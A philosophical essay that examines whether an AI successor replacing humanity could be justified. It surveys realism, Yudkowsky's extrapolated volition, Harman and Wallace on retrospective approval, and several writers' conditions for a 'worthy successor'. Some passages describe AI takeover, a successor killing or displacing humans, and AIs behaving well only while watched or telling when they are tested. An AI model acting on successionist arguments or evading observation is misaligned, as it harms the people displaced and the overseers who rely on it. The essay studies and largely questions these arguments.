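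Even a successor that knew the moral truth might not care about it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it. If so, a paperclip maximizer could know that killing people is wrong and kill them anyway. If not, a machine that feels no reluctance hasn't really made the judgement, even if it can recite every argument for it, and we can't assume that more intelligence would change this. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) admits that at sixteen he thought he could create a friendly AI just by building a powerful self-improving system and letting it go, which he had since come to consider a huge blunder.

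The philosopher Sharon Street rejects realism. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she starts from the fact that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. A realist can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near correct. Or the realist can say that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks the better explanation is that parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not any moral truth was involved. She concludes that nothing is valuable independently of beings who value it. In her constructivism, a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from that person's own values together with the facts.

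On this view, people can still be wrong. A slave-owner who valued honesty and had lied to himself about his slaves' suffering was mistaken by his own standards, so part of the argument from past error survives. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued torture above everything would have reason to torture. Likewise, a successor with perfectly consistent values that we find horrible would make no mistake in acting on them, and neither would we in doing everything we could to stop it. A constructivist can't tell humans they ought to give way because the successor knows better, unless what it knows bears on something humans already value.

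Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, such as a particular society's. "Better" is then incomplete until someone says by whose standard, just as "to the left" is until someone says from where. Carlsmith recalls a story by Yudkowsky about aliens who eat their own children. The children suffer, but the aliens approved of the practice on reflection, so they kept it even after they became able to change themselves. Their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". On a relativist account, humans who call the practice bad and aliens who call it good don't contradict each other.

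As Williams notes, relativism removes the worry about a hidden moral catastrophe, because a society that follows its own standards can't be violating any further standard. But it also removes the basis for successionists' complaint about humanity's record. A relativist can say that slavery was wrong by our standards and that a successor would be better by its own, but this doesn't settle whether the successor's standards should matter to us.

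### Idealised human values

One can criticise present values without abandoning human values by appealing to an idealised version of them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* attempts to define that version. He proposed it as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI, so that its programmers wouldn't impose their own morality on everybody else.

He begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. Humanity's extrapolated volition is likewise "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if we had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. It includes only wishes on which people would broadly agree, and it gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.

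Yudkowsky's method corrects motives as well as facts. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. He hopes the AI could do something similar for whole societies and find practices that seem harmless now but that we would later regret as we regret slavery. He thus takes the argument from past error seriously but leaves the final say with humans.

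Yudkowsky also recognises that people could easily abuse the idea. He thinks nobody should claim to know a friend's true wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's wishes while Fred protested. The same doubt applies to anyone who says that humanity would welcome its replacement if it understood more.

He tentatively suggests that the AI should need much more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. If our distant, wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but not to fill people's lives with it now. Applied to succession, the rule would require far stronger evidence for replacing humanity than for waiting.

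### How much a small difference matters

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the standard has to be human because a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind that has all our values except the dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or of love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything, so it spends its existence in a pleasant illusion. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

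He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and lives he couldn't understand. But he argues that anyone who prefers such a galaxy to one full of paperclips is using human values, even if those values feel like mere open-mindedness. They exist in human brains because of our particular history, and other minds won't develop them just by being intelligent.

The examples don't prove that every small departure from our values would be a disaster, because leaving out consciousness is a large departure. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, and that the fragile part is defining them. A commenter in the same discussion adds that many of our values, perhaps including autonomy, are only means to other ends, and that leaving one of those out of a machine's ultimate goals would make no difference.

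*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Optimising means searching for whatever scores highest by some measure. A mild search among familiar options usually finds something that is also good by other measures, but an extreme search may find something that scores very highly and is worthless in every other way. A successor that pursued several goals in moderation would therefore be less dangerous than one that pursued a single goal to the extreme, even if both had values slightly different from ours.

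### Would people agree after reflection?

If small differences in values matter that much, the differences between humans should matter too. Carlsmith makes this objection in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, a later essay in the same series as *Deep atheism and AI risk*. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a machine that fakes reality. Yudkowsky treats both as futures that have lost all value. By his standard, friends who still held these views after reflection would be no better than paperclip maximizers.

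Yudkowsky could reply that people's values would converge if they reflected on them. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, which makes agreement more likely between two people than between a person and an AI, but nobody has shown that humans are similar enough for their values to converge.

He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines, which explains why agreement today may be misleading. Between two stations in the San Francisco area, a passenger can take any line because they all follow the same route. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories similarly lead to the same judgments in ordinary cases, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but to different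 ones when someone takes them to extremes. One utilitarian wants to fill the universe with bliss, while another, who cares only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty.

The problem is worse if realism is false. In another passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that evidence can correct wrong beliefs but not ultimate goals, so many different sets of goals could each survive reflection. Yudkowsky means this as a warning about AI, but Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to humans too. People also want things for themselves and their families, and two egoists could keep wanting the same house even if both were perfectly informed.

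Some evidence supports Carlsmith's view. In *Designing AI with Rights* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza observe that moral theory has been contentious for centuries and shows no sign of consensus. This doesn't test his view directly, because the philosophers who disagreed didn't know everything relevant or have unlimited time to think. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Education might explain the whole difference between them, or some of it might remain however much each learned.

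Yudkowsky had already said it was quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover, and he admitted that different reasonable definitions of our extrapolated wishes might lead to different results. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to shut down safely instead of guessing. Carlsmith's objection shows that idealised values may leave many of our questions unanswered, but because Yudkowsky allowed for this, it doesn't show that the proposal is incoherent.

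Idealised human values could rule out many successors without being able to rank the rest. People who disagree about the best possible future might all reject a universe of unconscious machines, or one in which children suffer for their parents' amusement.

Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that we should trust nobody. He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with complete control of the universe. Humans have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because nobody has that much power. One reader of the essay adds that ordinary population growth fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and that this doesn't seem to make us worse off. This is reassuring about others whose power roughly equals ours, but much less so about a successor that has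 replaced humanity.

### One society, four verdicts

The members of a successor society might share every thought and feeling as it occurs. They would be unable to keep secrets and would never be lonely. They would live long, cheerful lives and wouldn't want to change anything. Whether such a society would be progress depends on whose standards we use to judge it.

| Standard | Likely verdict | What could change it |
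|---|---|---|
| Present human standards | Mixed, and probably a loss overall | How much weight people give to loneliness |
| Idealised human values | Uncertain | Whether people would still want privacy once nobody could use their secrets against them |
| The successor's own standards | Clear progress | Evidence that the members would disapprove if they knew more |
| Moral realism | Whatever the moral truth implies | Whether privacy matters in itself or only well-being does |

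The loss of privacy would trouble most people by present standards. Schwitzgebel lists privacy, health care and the vote among the things we normally owe to any person. But people don't all value privacy equally. A widower who hasn't spoken to anyone for a week might happily give it up for company, while a teenager who keeps a diary probably wouldn't.

Reflection might settle some of this disagreement. We want privacy partly because other people can use what they learn to cheat, mock or control us. If that were the only reason, people who understood the new society would see that its members no longer needed protection. But some of us also want a part of life that belongs to nobody else, and we might go on wanting it even if everyone were kind. People could therefore still disagree after very long reflection.

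The members would probably look back on us with pity, as we might look back on people who lived without anaesthetics. A realist could say that they were right if only well-being matters, but that if privacy matters in itself, they had lost something important without noticing.

All four verdicts assume that the society has separate members. If the sharing went far enough, they might have merged into a single mind, like Schwitzgebel's copies on Wednesday. The sharing would then not invade anyone's privacy or cure anyone's loneliness, because there would be no separate people to intrude on each other or keep each other company.

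## Whether a successor's approval of itself counts

The members of a society that shared every thought would probably be glad that someone had created it. A builder might reason from this that, whatever people think of a successor now, it will be pleased that it exists, so creating it will turn out to have been right. If this argument works, nobody has to settle whose standards to use, because the only judges left at the end will agree.

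The argument resembles everyday reasoning that works well. For example, someone who can't decide whether to work on a paper or see a film chooses to work because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did.

### When "I'll be glad I did it" goes wrong

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) discusses cases where this reasoning seems to go wrong. In one, a girl of fourteen is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. She is right, but she should still wait.

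In another case, parents can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse, they will probably come to love an adult whose deafness has greatly shaped his character and friendships, and they'll be glad they didn't turn him into someone else. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts that a deaf child's life will go worse without the implant, and suggests that parents who refuse it may be making the right decision for a bad reason. But the girl's case doesn't depend on that dispute, and one clear case is enough to show that the reasoning can fail.

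The young mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer a world with her son in it, so the trouble isn't that she is deluded. Harman has already set aside foolish or misinformed gladness, such as that of someone who takes a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices.

Harman thinks the faulty reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later and that you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. A similar rule for beliefs is plausible because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth stays the same, so you can treat a better-informed future self as an expert. But which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom you love, and the girl can't love a child who doesn't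 exist yet. The preference she will reasonably have later would be unreasonable now.

If a writer will be glad she worked on her paper, that gladness is good evidence that she should work on it, because the same benefits will make her glad and give her reason to work. Harman thinks gladness stops being good evidence when it comes from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A successor's gladness would probably be poor evidence for both reasons. The successor would be attached to its own life and companions, and it might see nothing of itself in the humans who would have lived instead.

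### Being unable to regret something

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) explains how people come to affirm past events that they had good reason to prevent. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) defines affirming an event as preferring that it happened, and regretting it completely as preferring that it hadn't. A mother who affirms her child's existence commits herself to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including a decision she shouldn't have made. Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic". But being unable to regret the decision doesn't justify it. Thomas Nagel's review of the book in the London Review of Books, also titled *The View from Here*, gives the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes. Your friend should have kept his promise, even though you can't wish that he had.

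Attachment to your own life may commit you to affirming events from long before you were born. If your grandparents met in a refugee camp, those events may include the war that drove them there, but nobody would conclude that the war was a good idea. Similarly, a successor might be unable to wish that humanity had not ended, but that wouldn't be evidence that people should have allowed it to end.

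Nagel doubts that our attachments commit us to so much, and suggests that we can take most of history as given. Another reviewer of *The View from Here*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is surprised at how little Wallace does to defend the dynamic. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace accepts that someone could coherently love a person without taking any view of the events that led to that person's existence. If the critics are right, the successor's gladness proves even less, because the successor could be glad to exist and still wish that nobody had killed the humans.

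Wallace also discusses an imaginary version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and finds greatness in Tahiti. The example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about moral catastrophes), who thought that success could justify the desertion in retrospect. Wallace disagrees and thinks Gauguin should feel deeply torn, because the people he wronged still exist and still have a complaint against him. The young mother's situation is different. Her child had a claim to better care than she could give, but is glad to be alive and doesn't wish she had decided otherwise.

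Humans who lived on under a successor that had taken power from them would still have a complaint, like Gauguin's family. If the successor had killed them all, nobody would be left to complain, but the dead would never have given up their complaint. The successor's makers would therefore not be like the young mother, whose child has considered the complaint and prefers to be alive.

### Asking the vampires

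The girl can at least predict how she will feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices we can't know enough about our future lives to compare them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire, with no way back. In her version, modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and your friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it's fabulous.

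You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one would also change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience like this transformative, and thinks having a first child can be one. The usual way to make a decision is to value each outcome and weigh it by its probability, but here you can't work out what the new life would be worth to you. You also can't simply rely on the vampires' judgment. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul wonders whether the bite twists their desires.

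Some philosophers think other people's reports can be enough to make a choice sensible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, so it would be sensible to look even though nobody can describe what it's like. But a vampire's bite might change what people enjoy, while looking into the box doesn't. It also matters whether the witnesses are like you. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't assume that her chance is a half. People deciding whether to create a successor would have even less to go on, because no earlier species has replaced itself and told us the result.

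Paul's own solution is that you can rationally choose a new life to discover what it's like, whether it turns out good or bad. That may be a good reason to become a vampire, but the encyclopedia points out that it fits badly when the choice involves other people. Curiosity would be a very poor reason to displace eight billion people.

### Choosing for someone else

In the vampire case, the same person makes the choice, goes through the change and judges it afterwards. Someone who merges with a machine is in roughly the same position. When a company builds an AI that replaces humanity, the company makes the choice, the AI approves of it afterwards, and everyone else is replaced.

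Howard examines how parents justify decisions, such as requiring piano lessons, by telling a child "you'll be glad I did it". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defends such decisions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom. Howard points out that even a successful wager could show only that the parents treated that child acceptably. John may love the surprise party his friends throw him, but it could still spoil the dinner his husband was planning to cook. Similarly, a successor's gladness might suggest that its makers had met their duties to it, but the people it displaced could still have a complaint.

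Being pleased with a result is also different from approving of the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can welcome the money and still think the parent was reckless. A successor with good judgement might think the same of the people who built it.

### Two contented futures

Suppose that people in 2050 have to decide whether to let a successor replace them. If they stay in charge, their descendants in 2150 will love their families and cities and be glad that nobody gave them up. If the successor takes over, it will love its own companions and projects and be glad that humanity made way. Both attitudes may be reasonable and well informed. Later approval can't rank the two outcomes, because if it were enough to make a choice right, both choices would be right, even though people can make only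 one.

People can make the wrong choice and still be glad of it later. The fourteen-year-old girl will be glad whether she has a baby now or waits and has a different child in her twenties, yet having a baby now is still the worse choice. Howard thinks that when someone would reasonably be glad either way, we have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

The choice we would be more intensely glad of isn't always the one we should make. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable. If she didn't, she would be glad of her choice, but much less intensely, because people feel less strongly about prudence than about love. She still shouldn't have another child. Similarly, a successor with stronger feelings than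 ours might be far more attached to its existence than we are to ours, but this wouldn't show that we should have created it.

The number of successors who approve of themselves wouldn't make their approval count for more, because a successor that could copy itself could produce as many approvers as it liked once people had created it. The copies' happiness might make the world better, but their approval would add nothing to that argument.

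On Howard's view, approval can support a choice if the person affected would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative. So a successor's approval might count in favour of replacement if humans who stayed in charge were sure to wish they had made way. Harman is wary even of this, because if love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a good one.

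### Approval by design

Parents can influence what a child will value, but the maker of an AI might be able to decide it in advance. Howard discusses a case from the philosopher John Rawls in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards, she endorses both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by pointing to her approval, but the only explanation he can give for her approval is that he treated her.

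Howard thinks Rawls rejects such justifications too quickly. All our values have causes, and the patient might develop good reasons of her own for the new belief. The same is true of our gladness at being alive, which probably comes largely from natural selection. So a successor's approval of itself isn't worthless just because someone caused it.

A successor's approval of itself is evidence that replacing humanity was good only if the successor would have been less likely to approve had the replacement been bad. Suppose we start by thinking that good and bad are equally likely. If the successor would approve in 95 per cent of the good cases and 20 per cent of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance that the replacement was good from 50 to about 83 per cent. If its makers designed it to approve in 90 per cent of the bad cases as well, the chance rises only to about 51 per cent. If it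 would approve in every case, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

A company could produce this result without intending to. It might discard every version that expressed doubts about replacing people, until it had one that didn't. It could use the same methods to make a machine that was delighted to remain a servant, so a company that can design a machine's approval can get it to approve of either future.

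Howard also retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blesses his father for it. Howard objects that the father took away most of the other lives his son could have led. The son's contentment might therefore be an adaptive preference, meaning that he unconsciously came to want what was still available. A maker who gave an AI one purpose and no ability to want another would go further than the father, because the AI would never have had any other life to lose. Its contentment could be sincere without showing that the purpose was worth having.

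### What approval can still show

If a successor is sincerely glad to be alive, it probably isn't in constant agony, which would matter by present human standards and almost certainly by idealised ones. But its makers might have trained it to say it was glad whatever it felt, or even if it felt nothing, so people would need other evidence that it was sincere.

A successor's regret could be stronger evidence than its approval. In the example where the makers designed the successor to approve in most of the bad cases too, its disapproval would lower the chance that the replacement was good from 50 to about 33 per cent, while its approval would raise that chance by only about one percentage point.

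Approval that the successor reached through good reasoning would deserve more weight than approval its makers installed. Good reasoning isn't enough, though. The young mother in Harman's example makes no mistake when she prefers a world with her son in it. Likewise, a successor that starts from attachment to its own life can reason flawlessly and still give us no reason to have created it. If it has discovered something that humans also have reason to care about, it can tell us, and we could then judge the discovery itself. The successor's approval would hardly matter in that case.

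It might be better to ask the successor about a choice it has no stake in, such as whether another species, in the position humanity was in before it built the successor, should build its own replacement. In a passage that Nagel quotes, Wallace says that someone can consistently be glad of his own disability and choose that his children not have it. Likewise, the successor could be glad that it exists and still advise the other species against building a replacement. Its makers could have fixed this answer too, but at least it wouldn't depend on the successor's love for its own life.

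## Tests proposed for an acceptable successor

If a successor's approval of itself is weak evidence, people have to set conditions for an acceptable one before they build it. Sutton sets no conditions, but several other writers who are open to a successor do. Most of them start with consciousness, because they fear a future full of activity that nobody experiences.

### A rich world with nobody in it

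In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people have learned to upload their minds as software, which they can copy, take apart and combine with other software. An uploaded person could hire a specialised module that does arithmetic better than her own mind can, then hire others for language and planning. Each module would make her more productive, and rivals who did all their own thinking would lose business to her. The most efficient arrangement might be a network of modules that contains no complete person and perhaps no consciousness, even though nobody wanted that result.

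In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the minds stay whole but lose what makes their lives enjoyable. He suggests that humans may joke, dance and make art partly because these are hard-to-fake signs of health and talent. If an employer can inspect a mind directly, such displays waste time, and minds that only work will outcompete minds that also play. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a society with marvellous technology but nobody to benefit from it.

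Consciousness may be useful enough for competition to preserve it, as natural selection seems to have done in us. But nothing guarantees this, so testing a successor only once, when it takes over, may not be enough. A society of conscious machines could pass the test and then lose its consciousness over centuries of competition. Bostrom argued that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind did well. A successor would therefore need to be able to protect whatever made it acceptable.

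### Consciousness and the power to create

Faggella's "worthy successor" must be conscious, which rules out Bostrom's empty world. It must also be able to go on creating new powers and new forms of value. A successor that settled into permanent contentment would fail this second test, and would end the expansion of life beyond humanity that Faggella hopes for.

People could check the second criterion partly by observing what the successor does, but they would also have to judge whether what it creates is valuable. A successor might develop senses humans lack and an art based on them, or it might invent thousands of new paperclip shapes. Both would be new, but calling only the art a new form of value requires a prior view about what is worth having.

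The criteria could also conflict, because a successor that keeps rebuilding itself to gain new powers might discard its consciousness if consciousness slowed it down. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's wider definition, an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, "and (subsequently)" more moral value. But moral value doesn't follow from capability, since a patient too ill to speak matters more than the best chess engine.

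The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to ask for less. In the podcast episode *Martin Rees*, Faggella sums up his guest's position as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". By Faggella's account, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and thinks wasting the chance of a more diverse future would be worse than losing our species. Rees was more tentative in his book *On the Future* (2018). He wrote that a future belonging to machines would seem bleak if they were "zombies", which act conscious but feel nothing, and asked why we shouldn't welcome it if they were conscious.

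Consciousness is at most one condition among several, partly because conscious beings can be cruel. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what people want, warned in a 2018 essay against confusing an AI that can suffer, and whose treatment should therefore matter to us, with an AI whose goals would be good for the world if it achieved them. Someone who argues passionately that we should care how we treat an AI can end up assuming that its goals are good. A tyrant's capacity for pain is a reason not to torture him, but it doesn't entitle him to rule. Conscious successors might also be miserable, and a galaxy full of minds in pain would be worse than an empty one.

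### Values that grow out of ours

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's condition concerns where a successor's values come from. Faggella, in *Scott Aaronson*, describes a successor that meets it as AI "That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them". It would appeal to someone who thinks our present values contain mistakes but doesn't want to accept whatever comes next. The successor would need values that people could trace back to ours through a series of changes, each with a reason that holders of the earlier values could recognise. For example, concern for pigs might grow out of concern for dogs.

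Even so, a long series of reasonable-looking steps can end somewhere that people at the start would find horrifying. They might be wrong to be horrified, or one of the steps might have been a mistake that nobody noticed. The danger is greater if the successor supplies the arguments, because it could be very good at persuading people of things that aren't true.

Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, sets a related condition for machines with the same moral standing as humans. He concludes that we should prevent machines from becoming people if we can't hope to shape their moral values through education. He rejects programming as an alternative because it would take away a machine's chance to choose its own life, whereas a pupil can question and reject what she has learned. He wants robot children to grow up gradually, with their memories moving through a series of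 more mature devices. He would ban machines that are fully intelligent from the start, because a machine that never needed its parents' care might never become attached to them.

The freedom that makes education acceptable to Balistreri also makes it unreliable as a safeguard. A machine free to reject its teachers' values could also reject the rule against killing them. Human parents run a similar risk, but a badly raised child usually lacks the power to take over the world. Training today's AI is also hard to classify as education or programming. Developers give a system examples and reward some of its answers, which resembles teaching, but they also choose its training data and can alter it directly if they dislike the result.

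### Individuals, art and no conquest

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that a future without any consciousness might be a total loss, and that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Chatbots already run as millions of copies, and he isn't sure whether many of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

Alexander also hopes that art, science, philosophy and curiosity will survive. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to improve its machines. Art is less likely to survive. Like Bostrom, Alexander suspects that much of it comes from the urge to signal something to others, which an AI with a different relationship to individuality might lack. A successor that made pictures and songs unasked, with nothing to gain, would be better evidence that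 this condition had been met than one that made them on request, as present systems already do.

Alexander's last condition is that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. This rules out the alien fleet he imagines, even if its music is good. But machines could also push people out without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy until they had nowhere to live. Alexander's list doesn't settle whether that would count as force.

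Alexander doesn't expect AIs to meet his conditions by default. He thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. So his openness to a successor is no reason to do less safety work.

### How good is good enough?

Christiano calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. By "aligned" he means that the AI tries to do what the people in charge of it want. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to be worth at least 90.

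He doubts that most AIs would reach this level. He thinks it is as accurate to compare AIs with companies as with children, which is how people who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose tend to see them. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted descendant of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. Our sympathy would also be a poor test, because developers will be able to build AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted that such a machine deserved sympathy would look like a monster.

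*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people dismiss unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximizer. Its evidence includes a Twitter poll by its author, which is slight evidence of why some people hold the view and no evidence of what AIs will be like. Since companies exist, Christiano's company is also a better comparison than the paperclip maximizer.

He thinks some unaligned AIs would qualify, because of the golden rule. We would want an alien civilisation to treat us decently even if we had nothing to offer it, so we should be willing to do the same for others. He imagines simulating a planet until evolution produces a civilisation there, and then handing our world to it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, which he thinks would be better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation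 could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping its old one, so before handing anything over, the simulators would check whether the simulated people would give up their own world to others who passed the same check.

Christiano calls this plan completely insane and uses it only to argue that some good successors are possible. Even as a thought experiment, it could fail because the simulated people might suspect that someone is watching and behave well until they get out, a weakness he partly admits. A company testing an ordinary AI faces the same problem if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

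In 2018 he guessed that creating a good successor could recover about a quarter of the value people would expect to lose by building an unaligned AI, though he added that more thought might take this figure down to zero or above 90 per cent. His advice doesn't depend on this figure. Even if people knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people could then take longer to decide and still hand over control later. If they handed it over first, they might never get it back.

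### A successor as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, also treat a successor as a fallback, though for a different disaster. They want humanity to survive, but if climate change or an incurable virus made that impossible, they would want robots to carry on what was best in us. They draw on Guy Kahane's argument that if there is no life elsewhere, the end of life on Earth might be the end of all value in the universe. The philosopher Derek Shiller, by contrast, defends replacement even if no disaster threatens humanity.

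Lavazza and Vilaça require successors to be conscious or at least rational, so unlike Faggella and Rees, they would accept a successor that is rational but not conscious. They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother plans for a robot to imitate her seriously ill daughter so well that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Robots could similarly copy the memories, manners and tastes of real people, but not their antisocial tendencies. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that these robots would probably not be conscious and would preserve only part of what is valuable about us. But the robots could treat each other well and add to knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards something like humans.

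Someone would have to choose whom to copy. The candidates might be the young, artists with rich inner lives, or people of outstanding goodness, though a society made up entirely of kind and submissive robots might not flourish. Because people disagree deeply about this and a disaster would leave little time for debate, Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm select the traits, perhaps after a democratic vote to rely on it. But people would still disagree about what goal to give the algorithm, and Lavazza and Vilaça make part of that choice themselves when they suggest training it to favour non-violence and helpfulness.

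In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler objects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. He grants that prevention might fail and that ignoring the worst case would be irresponsible. His objection about rogue AI is harder to answer. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot successors might stop a superintelligence trying to destroy humanity. Erler replies that a network able to do this should also be able to save the humans, in which case nobody would need successors.

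Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might be a "super-successor", since humans would have made it and it would contain much of what we have been and done. Erler thinks this is unlikely. In a standard example, a machine that people built as a tool gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Such a machine might know everything humans ever wrote and still have none of the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want to preserve.

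Erler's main worry is about consciousness. He expects that few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we played brilliant chess or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good apart from how they feel. If these philosophers are right, and if memory and character make someone the same person over time, we could survive human extinction as unconscious machines. Erler thinks this view is coherent but isn't persuaded by it.

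The sleepwalker example is strong evidence that people want consciousness for themselves, and it makes a world of unconscious robots much less attractive. It doesn't affect the hope that such robots could bring back conscious life, because they would then be useful even if their own existence had no value. But the robots would have to succeed at something no scientist has yet managed, and then wait or work for an enormously long time. Erler concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, so anyone who takes the proposal seriously should ask how to build conscious AI and how to recognise it.

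### Every test is a human one

All of these writers would accept a successor only after judging it by things that humans care about. One of Lavazza and Vilaça's reviewers asked whether successors would be desirable only for us or for the successors too. Lavazza and Vilaça answered in a footnote that continuing value on Earth is objectively good for every entity we can conceive of. But we can conceive of a paperclip maximizer, and their claim could hold for it only if moral realism is correct.

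Faggella values consciousness and creativity more than the survival of our species, and plenty of humans would disagree with him. So he can't claim to have moved beyond human values while someone like Musk has not.

People also seem more likely to keep some of these conditions than others after long reflection. Alexander's preference for separate individuals might just reflect what we are used to, and a happy hive mind could fail his test for no good reason. It is much harder to imagine people deciding that it makes no difference whether anyone is conscious, although nobody knows how to check whether a successor meets that condition.

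### Whether anyone could check for consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by asking it about ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. A conscious being might grasp these easily. But such ideas are common in the writing that chatbots learn from, and Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced chatbots could easily pass unless their makers limited what they learned. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest giving robots a fixed lifespan and seeing whether they try to postpone death. Trying to do so wouldn't prove that a robot is conscious, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

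Researchers can also examine how a system works rather than what it says. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues work out what different scientific theories of consciousness imply for machines. According to one theory, for example, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once. Engineers can check whether an AI does this. Finding such features should make us more confident that a system is conscious, but how much more depends on how far we trust the theories, which conflict with one another.

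The philosopher Tom McClelland is more pessimistic. In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he argues that our evidence about consciousness comes from living creatures and can't show whether machines could be conscious, so we should neither affirm nor deny that they could. Others think machines probably can't be. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* discusses doubters, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who sometimes argue that consciousness requires "autopoiesis", the process by which living things maintain and construct themselves. The essay finds no reason why it should, and describes a simple AI system that would have autopoiesis anyway. Engineers might therefore be able to deliberately build a system that meets even this requirement and still not know whether it was conscious.

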